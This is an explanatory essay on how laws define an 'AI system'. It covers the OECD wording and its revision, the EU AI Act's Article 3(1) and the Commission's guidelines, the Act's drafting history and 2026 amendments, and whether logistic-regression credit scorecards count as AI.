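# Legal definitions of an AI system: what they cover and what they leave out

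## What does a legal definition of AI decide, and where does the common wording come from?

A law's definition of artificial intelligence (AI) determines which products the law covers. The European Union, China and several US states now have rules on AI. Their definitions differ, partly because lawmakers are concerned with different problems and partly because engineers have never agreed on what AI is. Many of the definitions still share whole phrases, most of which come from a short text that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental forum of mostly wealthy countries, agreed in 2019 and rewrote in 2023.

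### The first gate and the later ones

A law's material scope is the range of things it applies to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates this from the questions of who must comply, where, and from when. If a product doesn't meet a law's definition of AI, the company behind it has no obligations under that law, however much harm the product does, though older laws on privacy or discrimination may still apply. Under the EU's AI Act, a tool that is not an "AI system" is exempt from most of the rules, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025). Fines for breaking the Act's outright bans run up to 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

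A system can meet a law's definition of AI and still carry no duties. This is true of most products that meet the EU definition, because the Act attaches its duties to particular uses and risks. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state has since replaced, also had a very wide definition but imposed heavy duties only on systems used in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing or health care. It left out calculators and spell-checkers unless they made such decisions, and firms with fewer than 50 employees could qualify for lighter duties. Other limits include exemptions, such as the EU Act's exemption for research, and size thresholds.

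Schuett uses two terms common in the literature for flawed definitions. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that the law's own objective gives no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover. Over-inclusion is easier to correct, because a list of regulated uses or an exemption later in the statute can release a product that the definition should not have covered, though at the cost of some legal fees. Later provisions of this kind can't bring in a product that the definition left out. That is a reason to draft the definition broadly, and many legislatures have done so.

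Schuett has four more requirements: a definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to survive technical change. He tested existing definitions from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments, and judged that they met only the flexibility requirement. They covered game-playing programs that nobody needs to regulate. Some also excluded systems that fail dangerously. For example, defining AI as a machine that achieves its goals would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians. Schuett admits that his assessment is subjective.

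### Models, systems and ordinary software

In ordinary rule-based software, a programmer writes down every step, such as sending a reminder when an invoice is 30 days overdue. The program follows only those rules, and anyone who can read the code can explain why it produced a given result.

Machine learning replaces some of those hand-written rules with numbers that a computer sets. Developers choose a general mathematical form and supply examples. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers, called parameters, until the outputs fit the examples well. A large neural network has billions of parameters, and a person who reads them learns very little about why the network gave a particular answer.

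Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write it as a power of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a one followed by 25 zeros. It doesn't directly measure what a model can do. Lawmakers like it because a developer can estimate it and because a high enough threshold picks out a few major AI companies. Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) explain the second reason in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, the think tank Aspen Digital's handbook of AI definitions for legislators.

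An AI model is the trained component of an AI system, which is the complete working product. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and standards, and found that definitions of "system" were far more common than definitions of "model". They propose working definitions for today's neural networks, in which a model is the trained parameters plus their architecture, and a system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot belong to the system rather than the model, because they contain no trained parameters.

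The EU Act makes a similar distinction in recital 97, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which says that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act has no general definition of "AI model", as JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out. It defines only the general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and gives providers of such models separate duties.

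Courts already have to decide whether fault lies with an AI application or with its underlying model. In a Chinese case described by Sun and colleagues, the court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It found the developers at fault, not the underlying model, because components they had added around the model had elicited the obscene output.

### Three ways to write the definition

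The oldest approach compares the machine with a person. The first definition of AI in US federal law, in the defence authorisation act that Congress passed in 2018, has five alternative parts, one of which covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human". Another approach lists techniques. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered software that used the "techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". A third approach describes what the system does, regardless of how it works. The OECD's definition covers systems that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Legislation combines these approaches. The 2021 EU proposal joined its list to a functional test close to the OECD's, and another part of the US defence definition names machine learning.

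O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes two trade-offs for drafters. One is between defining AI by comparison with people and defining it by technical description. Comparison with people stays current longer because it does not depend on any particular method, and it keeps attention on the setting in which people encounter the system. But it is vague. Schuett objects that nobody agrees on what human intelligence is, and taken literally the comparison covers a pocket calculator, since long division takes some intelligence when a person does it. Technical description gives firms and courts a firmer test but goes out of date. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of image generators. The OECD's 2019 text mentioned only predictions, recommendations and decisions, so it arguably left out systems that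 make pictures or prose.

A technique list can also be too broad. AI shares its methods with statistics and signal processing, so a long list covers a great deal of ordinary engineering. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission (2021)* raised this objection to the EU proposal within weeks of its publication, and added that no one had ever tried to regulate signal processing so broadly without regard to its use.

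O'Shaughnessy's other trade-off is whether to cover only complex modern systems or simple algorithms too. A broad definition can cover too much. In 2017, New York City's council created a task force on the city's "automated decision systems", and a city agency objected that the working definition might include spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen-month term, the task force had narrowed its goal from examining how the city used such systems to deciding which ones deserved oversight. A narrow definition can leave out simple algorithms that raise the same concerns as complex ones. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, UK regulators used an algorithm to derive grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. Its statistical methods were decades old, but it raised the same worries about bias as a modern neural network, and the outcry led senior officials to resign.

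O'Shaughnessy thinks regulators should start with a broad definition and narrow its scope only where enforcement requires it or where a harm is peculiar to complex systems. One route he suggests is to put a broad, human-based definition in the statute and have agencies write precise ones beneath it. The UK case supports him on breadth, but leaving the precise definitions to agencies looks less secure in the United States than it did when he wrote. In 2024 the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret statutes, and Cavello and colleagues argue that Congress now has to get its definitions right in the statutory text.

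### The OECD wording, before and after

The common wording comes from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The Council revised the definition on 8 November 2023. It revised other parts of the document in May 2024, which is why some American writers refer to a "2024" definition. The 2019 and 2023 definitions both begin with a "machine-based system" but differ after that.

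| Element | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | can "make" its outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
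| Independence and change | "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The new phrase about objectives allows for aims that no one wrote down. In its note on the revision, the OECD gives the example of a self-driving system that engineers program to obey traffic rules. Protecting lives is an implicit objective of that system. A large language model acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback on its answers. The lineage entries that Custis, Walker and colleagues wrote for the Aspen handbook include opposing views of this change. The computer scientist Christine Custis thinks that "human-defined" fits badly with AI agents, whose objectives people may not have set. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, finds "implicit objectives" unclear even to specialists, and regrets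 that the text no longer mentions the people who build these systems.

The word "infers" has caused the most trouble. The OECD explains that a system infers how to generate an output when it computes that output by passing an input through one or more models and algorithms. An image classifier does this when it runs a picture's pixels through its network. The OECD counts rules as well as data among the inputs, so it does not seem to have meant the word to exclude rule-based software.

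Mitchell reads "infer" differently. In everyday English, she argues, it means to reason, which invites people to imagine a thinking machine. In technical English, she says, it is a machine learning term, so the definition misses older AI such as the rule-based chatbot ELIZA. She also objects that the definition covers a traditional weather forecast, computed from sensor readings and physics equations, which few people would call AI. These two objections about coverage are hard to reconcile under one reading of the word. If "infers" means only "computes through a model", the definition covers the forecast and probably ELIZA too. If it means "applies something learned from data", the definition covers neither. The OECD's text doesn't settle which meaning applies. The EU later had to choose, because its Act made the "capability to infer" a condition.

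The OECD added "content" in response to generative AI. It calls the change a clarification, arguing that text and images are technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions. If that is right, laws with the 2019 wording already cover chatbots, but if O'Shaughnessy's doubt was sound, some of those laws may not.

"Adaptiveness" refers to systems that keep changing in use, such as a voice recogniser that adjusts to its owner. The rewritten last sentence also makes clear that autonomy varies between systems, whereas the old one could be read as saying that a single system's autonomy varies. In both versions the sentence seems to describe AI systems in general, and a product does not obviously need any particular amount of autonomy or adaptiveness to qualify. Replacing "real" with "physical" is a minor correction, since virtual environments are real too.

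### Who copied which version

OECD recommendations are not legally binding, so the wording has legal force only where a legislature has put it into law. The G20 countries drew their 2019 AI principles from the Recommendation. The US Congress followed the 2019 wording in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 and added that the system perceives its environment, abstracts what it perceives into models, and uses those models to formulate options. Presidents Biden and Trump used that definition in six executive orders between 2023 and 2025. NIST, the US standards agency, also adapted the 2019 text for its risk management framework.

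Colorado's 2024 Act followed the 2023 wording closely, including "infers" and the "explicit or implicit objective". It never took effect in that form. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, effective from January 2027, and that the new law covers "automated decision-making technology" instead of AI.

The EU switched from the OECD's 2019 definition to the revised one while drafting its AI Act. Its 2021 proposal used the older phrase "human-defined objectives", and Custis and colleagues still list the Act among the users of the 2019 text. The final Act of 2024 uses "infers" and "explicit or implicit objectives", which Sun and colleagues trace to the revised version. The EU also influenced the OECD, which drafted its revision with the EU's negotiations in mind, hoping for a common definition.

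Copying the wording into statutes put it to a more demanding use. The explanatory memorandum on the revision (OECD, 2024) presents the definition as settling what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the Recommendation, a set of principles that carries no fines. The memorandum also deliberately leaves liability aside, as Sun and colleagues note. An overly broad definition does almost no harm in a document of that kind, but in a statute someone has to bear the consequences.

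### Five test systems

The same five examples will serve to test each law's definition.

- A chatbot, meaning a large language model with an interface and a company's instructions around it. Lawmakers revised their definitions with this product in mind, so a definition that misses it has failed at the obvious case.
- A protein-design model, trained on biological sequences, that proposes new proteins with a wanted property. Its developers may release it as a file of parameters with no interface, in which case it is a model and not yet a system. It also makes no decisions about people, which is where many laws place their duties.
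- A credit scorecard built with logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current AI boom. The lender multiplies facts about an applicant by fixed weights, adds them up to a total z, and converts the total into a probability of default, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of −2 gives about 12%. A computer learned the weights from past loans, but a clerk could work out any score on paper.
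- A hand-written benefits rule: if a household's monthly income is below a set amount and it includes a child, pay the allowance. Officials wrote every part of it, and a mistake in it can deprive thousands of families of money.
- A caseworker who follows a computer's risk score. The software ranks the files, and she opens an investigation whenever the score is high, although nothing obliges her to. The OECD's 2019 background work allowed for human parts in an AI system, so that, in the example Sun and colleagues give, the bank staff who approve or refuse a loan would belong to the credit-scoring system. Few readers of a statute would guess that, and a law that covers only decisions made by machines might not reach her office at all.

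## What counts as an AI system in the European Union?

The OECD never settled whether a system "infers" whenever it computes through a model, or only when it applies something learned from data. In the EU, the answer determines whether a product falls under the AI Act, because Article 3(1) uses the verb to define an AI system. That definition has applied since 2 February 2025, when the Act's first bans took effect. The fullest official interpretation of it is the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dated 29 July 2025. The Act required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to write these guidelines, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

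### The seven elements

The Commission divides Article 3(1) into seven elements, and ordinary software meets most of them. The table shows whether each one applies to a hand-written program that sends a reminder when an invoice is 30 days overdue.

| Element | Wording in Article 3(1) | The invoice program |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | "a machine-based system" | Yes. It runs on a computer. |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Yes, on most readings. It sends reminders overnight with nobody present. |
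| Adaptiveness | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | It never changes, but this element is optional. |
| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Yes. The objective is to get bills paid. |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | No. A programmer worked out in advance how to generate them. |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Yes. It decides which customers get a letter. |
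| Effect | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Yes. An email arrives and a customer may pay. |

Almost anything people might call AI is machine-based. The Commission counts quantum computers, as well as biological or organic systems if they provide computing capacity. A credit score that a clerk works out on paper falls outside the definition, but the same calculation run on a bank's server meets the machine-based requirement.

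The autonomy requirement excludes slightly more systems. Recital 12 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the reasons for its articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they have no binding force of their own. The Commission treats autonomy as a necessary condition that rules out only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. A system meets this condition even if a person types in every input, provided that it then produces an output that the person did not control by hand or specify exactly.

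One could argue that the invoice program also fails the autonomy requirement, since its programmer fixed the text and timing of every letter. On that reading, autonomy adds little to the inference test. The Commission writes that the two notions "go hand in hand".

Adaptiveness, in recital 12, means a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. The Commission reads the word "may" in the definition literally, so a system can be an AI system without this capacity. A developer will often train a spam filter with machine learning and fix its parameters before release, so that it treats the same email next year exactly as it does today. The Commission's reading is preferable in practice because, if adaptiveness were a condition, developers could leave the Act's scope by freezing a model in this way.

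The requirement that a system have objectives excludes nothing in practice, because any working program has some goal, and the goal can be implicit. The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. A company's document assistant might have the objective of answering questions accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with certain tasks. Intended purpose helps determine whether the Act treats a system as high-risk.

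The list of outputs is open, as "such as" indicates, and the Commission accepts that software without any AI has made predictions for decades and can also make recommendations. A recommendation becomes a decision when a system applies it automatically, but it counts as an output either way. A program that ranks files for a caseworker therefore produces a qualifying output even though she decides which families to investigate. The requirement that outputs "can" influence an environment is just as easy to meet, since the environment may be a data flow or another piece of software.

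### What "infers" requires

Recital 12 calls the capability to infer "a key characteristic" of AI systems, and the Commission calls it indispensable. The recital uses the phrase to refer both to obtaining outputs, which nearly all software does, and to deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which very little traditional software can do.

The European Commission resolves the ambiguity by looking at how developers built the system. It divides a system's life into a building phase and a use phase, and an element of the definition need not be present in both. In its view, "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the building phase. For a spam filter, people label emails as spam or not spam, and a training procedure works out from those examples how to classify new ones. In the invoice program, by contrast, a person wrote the whole method.

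This reading is narrower than the OECD's own. It also brings techniques back into the definition. Recital 12 names two families of technique that enable inference, machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", but Article 3(1) mentions neither.

Machine learning is the easier family to recognise. The Commission includes training on labelled examples, as with the spam filter, and searching for patterns in unlabelled data, as when a drug company groups chemical compounds by similarity. It also includes systems that learn by trial and error, such as a robot arm that practises grasping, and language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. A chatbot therefore easily meets the definition. A finished protein-design product would too, but a file containing only its model's parameters would not.

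Recital 12 excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". This excludes both the invoice program and the hand-written benefits rule, so the AI Act would not protect families who lost their allowance through a mistake in that rule. The definition depends on how people made the software, regardless of the harm it can do.

The credit scorecard is harder to classify because its learned weights suggest machine learning, but the guidelines exclude some simple statistical systems even though these systems can infer.

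### An AI system that learns nothing from data

The boundary is much less clear for logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Commission's example is the early expert system for medical diagnosis. Programmers build one by encoding the knowledge of a group of doctors as facts and rules. A separate program, usually called an inference engine, then applies the rules to a patient.

Suppose one rule is "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis" and another is "if meningitis is suspected, recommend a spinal tap". A doctor enters the fever and the stiff neck. The engine applies the meningitis rule, adds suspected meningitis to its facts, finds that the spinal tap rule now applies, and recommends the procedure. No rule links a stiff neck directly to a spinal tap, so the engine reaches the recommendation by combining the two rules, without any training data.

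The Act's binding text supports the Commission in counting such systems as AI. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data behind high-risk AI systems. Its paragraph 6, as restated in 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), applies those standards only to the testing data of high-risk systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models". The paragraph would have no purpose if every AI system learned from data. Another 2026 addition also supports the Commission. It requires notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some high-risk systems, to state which types of AI they are competent to assess, and one of the official codes covers expert and knowledge-based systems.

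But doctors and programmers wrote every rule in the diagnostic system, so the exclusion for rules "defined solely by natural persons" could cover it if read literally. The best reply relies on the rest of the recital, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". On this view, an expert system counts as AI because it reasons, and the invoice program does not because it only executes an instruction.

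That works for the clear cases but less well for the benefits rule, which also makes a small deduction, that a payment is due because the income is below the limit and there is a child. The expert system takes more steps, but the Act sets no minimum number of steps for reasoning. Real benefits law has hundreds of conditions that refer to one another. An agency could write them as ordinary code or load them into an inference engine, and the payments would be exactly the same. Under the Commission's description, only the engine looks like an AI technique.

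The guidelines do not help much here. They count early diagnostic expert systems as AI but later refer to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how the two groups differ. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and declines to give exhaustive lists, which is reasonable for a fast-moving technology but leaves an agency's lawyers to guess whether a system qualifies.

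### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The two families of technique in recital 12 remain from a longer list in the Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. The proposal defined an AI system as software that developers had built with at least one technique from an annex and that could generate outputs that influenced its environment, in pursuit of objectives that people had set. The annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, had three groups: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

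The proposal explicitly aimed to combine legal certainty with flexibility. The list provided certainty, and the power to amend it by delegated act provided flexibility. A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes itself and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

National governments objected almost immediately that the list was too broad. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper from the body in which national ministers negotiate EU laws, collects comments from 17 of them. Austria wrote that the definition would classify "almost any modern software code" as AI. Estonia thought it included much that people consider "just IT". Belgium noted that randomised controlled trials in medicine use statistical approaches, but that few people would call them AI. Slovakia asked for a real example of an AI system that used only the techniques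 in the statistical group, and doubted that one existed.

Portugal objected that practically every computational technique qualified as AI under the proposal, which defined AI as software that used the methods in its annex. Those included logical and statistical methods, and reading the annex as covering only the ones that belong to AI would make the definition circular.

The Dutch and Swedish comments give fairly good reasons to think that the proposal's broad definition of AI could do harm, even though the heavy duties applied only to high-risk uses. When a whole field of activity counts as high-risk, the definition is one of the few things left that limit which systems the duties cover. The Netherlands pointed out that the high-risk areas were also broad, and that the combination could burden small firms over systems with minimal risk. Sweden gave the example of police work, where the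 proposal would have covered "simple" information systems with fixed algorithms.

The governments disagreed on the remedy. Estonia wanted to keep only the more complicated kinds of machine learning. The Czech Republic and Poland wanted to remove statistical methods, and the Czech comments named regression in particular. Spain proposed replacing "software" with "machine-based system" and adding degrees of autonomy, both already in the OECD's text. Denmark also wanted to add autonomy, plus a recital clarifying that codified rules were not AI.

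Denmark also disliked the power to amend the annex. The EU treaties let legislators delegate only the "non-essential" parts of a law, and Denmark asked the Council's lawyers whether a definition that set the scope of the whole Act could count as non-essential.

The Council's position, adopted on 6 December 2022, dropped the statistical group of techniques (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). According to Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a law firm's summary, a system now needed "elements of autonomy" and had to infer how to achieve its objectives through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The Commission kept a power to specify what the logic-based group included. The EU's draft thus used the verb "infer" eleven months before the OECD put it in its own definition. The employers' federation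 BusinessEurope commended the Council's decisions on the definition but remained "gravely troubled" by the Act's overall direction.

In Parliament, left-of-centre members had pushed for a broader definition, while conservative groups were closer to the OECD's wording, Biometric Update's *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition* reported in March 2023, citing the news outlet Euractiv. Members had by then moved the definition from the annex to an article, which stopped the Commission from altering it later. Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *European Parliament's Negotiation Position on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists alignment with the OECD as one of the key changes.

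Lawyers disagreed about whether Parliament had narrowed the definition. *In the global race to regulate AI*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, groups Parliament with the Council as trying to narrow the Commission's text. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* calls Parliament's version much broader than the earlier ones. The wording better supports Chambers. Parliament's definition didn't list techniques or require a system to infer, so the invoice program would probably have met it. Read literally, Parliament's wording was perhaps the widest of the drafts, although the conservative groups had favoured it as the narrower option.

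| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Absent | "elements of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Inference | Absent | Infers how to achieve objectives | Absent | Infers how to generate outputs |
| Objectives | Human-defined | A given set | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
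| Techniques | Three groups, in an annex | Two groups, in the definition | None | Two groups, in recital 12 |

The final text takes the machine-based system with explicit or implicit objectives from Parliament's position and inference from the Council's. The Council's two families of technique appear only in recital 12. The text closely follows the OECD's revised wording, and Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. The outcome suited Denmark, because the Act includes autonomy and the recital excludes rules that people alone define, which is very nearly the clarification Denmark had requested in 2021. The Act did not adopt Estonia's narrower idea of AI and still covers expert systems.

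Moving the list to a recital had drawbacks. Unlike an annex, the recital does not bind the courts, and changing it would take new legislation, whereas the Commission could have updated an annex. Members of Parliament had wanted to keep the Commission from controlling the definition, but it still has a good deal of influence through its guidelines, at least until the Court of Justice rules.

### The 2026 amendments

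The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but left the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its only changes to the Act's list of definitions are new wording for "safety component" and two entries on company size. The amendments affect how the Act treats systems that meet the definition.

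An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is through a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as certain kinds of biometric identification. The second is through product safety, when the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment. Annex I lists the relevant product laws and, in the final Act, no longer covers techniques.

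Legislators thought the old definition of "safety component" risked making too many systems high-risk. Under the new one, a component has a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system used solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count. In a lift, for example, software that detects a person in the doorway would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not. However, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, so the waiting-time software would be a safety component if a fault in it could move the lift with its doors open.

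The Omnibus removes machinery from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties, whose main start date had been 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The stated reason is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first finished standard appeared only in October 2026.

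The delay gives companies more time and also increases the number of exempt systems, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start remains exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years if the vendor makes no significant changes to its design. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

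Until December 2027, meeting the definition matters mainly for the Act's bans, its transparency rules and a duty to support staff in learning about AI. The Omnibus softened that duty and added to the bans. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For a system with another purpose, the ban on selling it applies only if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent it.

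## Are simple statistical models AI under EU law?

In paragraphs 40 to 51 of its guidelines, the European Commission places four groups of software outside the definition of an AI system, and it names logistic regression in one of them. It writes that some of this software can infer only "in a narrow manner", because it has a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust its own output. The Act does not distinguish between narrow and full inference, and a logistic regression scorecard ought to count as AI on the Commission's own reading of inference, since a computer learned its weights. The exclusion matters to lenders because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

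### The four exclusions

The least controversial group is basic data processing, meaning software that follows explicit instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its life, such as a database query that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month. The Commission also includes ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards, reasoning that a dashboard charts sales without recommending which products to promote. That reason is slightly odd, since it concerns a system's outputs, which are a separate element of the definition.

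Another excluded group is classical heuristics, which are shortcuts for finding a good solution when finding the exact one would take too long. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses a method called minimax. The program looks several turns ahead at its possible moves and the opponent's possible replies, and scores each resulting position with a formula that people wrote, perhaps nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. It assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move whose worst outcome is the least bad. The Commission excludes this program because it learned nothing from data, and adds that such systems may adapt less well than ones that learn.

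Neither reason fits the rest of the guidelines. In paragraph 39 the Commission counts expert systems and "search and optimisation methods" as AI, and none of these needs training data. The chess program searches, and its scoring formula encodes expert knowledge, much like the rules in a diagnostic system. Poor adaptability can't be the reason either, because adaptiveness is optional under Article 3(1). Nor can the Commission mean that the program is too simple, since the lawyers at Data Protection Report take the example to come from a ground-breaking and highly complex chess computer. The inconsistency also affects programs that assign pupils to schools, another high-risk use in Annex III. Such a program may also work by heuristic search, and its developer could find support in the guidelines for calling it AI or not.

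Simple prediction systems make up a third group. A shop might, for example, forecast tomorrow's bread sales by averaging sales from past days. The Commission accepts that such systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because a basic statistical learning rule could achieve the same performance (paragraph 49).

This gives a sensible answer for averages, but paragraph 49 applies to "all machine-based systems" that perform no better than a basic rule, however their developers built them. Suppose the shop trains a large neural network to forecast bread sales, and it is no more accurate than the average. Under the Commission's building-phase reading, the network is AI because it came from machine learning, but under paragraph 49 it is not. Schuett's objection to definitions that require a machine to achieve its goals applies here too, because a product could escape the law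 by working badly. If the shop retrained the same network on another year of sales and it then beat the average, it would become an AI system without any change in design. Data Protection Report adds that the guidelines set no clear boundary between "basic" and "advanced" methods.

The last group, which is the one that matters for credit, consists of systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up established methods. The Commission gives the example of a weather model that calculates air movement from physical equations and uses machine learning to approximate processes such as turbulence, which take a lot of computation. It reasons that the learned part improves computational performance and does not adjust the system's decision-making "in an intelligent way". This is fairly persuasive for the weather model, because the physical equations still produce the forecast. It is less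 persuasive for the Commission's other example, a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocates power and bandwidth accordingly, because the learned model seems to contribute directly to the decisions.

### The sentence about regression

Paragraph 42 of the Commission's guidelines excludes systems that "accelerate and approximate" well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission explains that these models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. According to recital 12 of the AI Act, however, an AI system's capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing. If that is true of all inference, the Commission's explanation contradicts the recital.

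The paragraph is hard to defend even if the recital's reference to inference by an AI system leaves room for a weaker kind of inference in other software. The capability to infer could then no longer separate AI from ordinary software by itself, and neither Article 3(1) nor the recital supplies the further threshold that would be needed. Regression also doesn't fit the Commission's own description of basic data processing, which covers only systems that do not learn at any stage, because estimating weights from past loans is a form of learning.

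Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) raise a different problem in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* Fitting a regression involves optimisation, because the computer looks for the weights that minimise a measure of error, but so does training almost any machine learning model. A finished regression also does not accelerate or approximate an optimisation method. Read literally, paragraph 42 might exclude only tools that help to compute a regression faster, and not a scorecard built with one. Data Protection Report reads it as possibly excluding regression itself, which seems closer to what the Commission intended.

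The Commission also says that long, established use may indicate that a system does not go beyond basic data processing. Data Protection Report suggests the reason may be that the Act targets new technologies whose risks people do not yet fully understand. That would be a coherent policy, but it is hard to find in the definition. It would also exclude diagnostic expert systems, which date from the 1970s and which the Commission counts as AI.

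### Five levels of inference

Poretschkin and Naeven propose a scale that grades systems by the extent to which data shaped how they turn input into output. Each level builds on the one before.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because people fixed the whole calculation | A hand-written rule, or a simple average |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Ordinary logistic regression |
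| 2 | Which of several ready-made structures to use | A regression that selects its own variables from a list |
| 3a | The structure itself, in the form of explicit rules | A decision tree |
| 3b | The structure itself, without explicit rules | A method that compares each new case with the most similar past cases |
| 4 | The features through which the system represents its inputs | Deep neural networks, including large language models |

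The scale builds on the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between two ways of working with data. In one, the analyst chooses a model's form and uses data to estimate its parameters. In the other, the form also comes from the data. The scale covers only systems that learn, so it does not apply to chess programs or expert systems.

It also doesn't set the legal threshold. Poretschkin and Naeven are confident that Level 0 falls outside the Act's definition and that Levels 3 and 4 fall within it. If paragraph 42 excludes regression, Level 1 also falls outside and Level 2 is somewhere in between. They also set out the opposite reading, in which fitting the weights already derives a model from data, so the capability to infer begins at Level 1.

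Recital 12 favours the wider reading, since it refers to deriving models from data and sets no minimum. The drafting history also gives that reading some support. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that the Council's 2022 compromise draft named logistic regression in a recital as a machine learning technique. The final recital doesn't name individual methods, and it is hard to tell whether the legislators changed their minds about regression or just wanted a shorter text.

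### Two scorecards from the same records

To see what the levels mean in practice, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It includes ten facts about each borrower, such as monthly income and past late payments, and whether the person fell more than 90 days behind on a debt. They discarded age and number of dependants for ethical reasons, built the scorecards on 70% of the records and kept the rest for testing.

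Developers usually build a scorecard in four steps. They divide each variable into bands, convert each band into a number, choose which variables to keep, and fit a logistic regression. The number for a band is its weight of evidence, which compares the band's share of reliable borrowers with its share of defaulters:

weight of evidence = ln(share of all non-defaulters in the band) − ln(share of all defaulters in the band)

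In one preliminary table, the lowest income band, up to 2,692 a month, contained 13.1% of the non-defaulters and 17.6% of the defaulters. Its weight is ln(0.131) − ln(0.176), or about −0.30, which counts against an applicant. The highest band, from 9,900 a month, has a weight of +0.45. After the regression, the developers rescale the results into points. In this experiment, 20 extra points meant double the odds of repayment.

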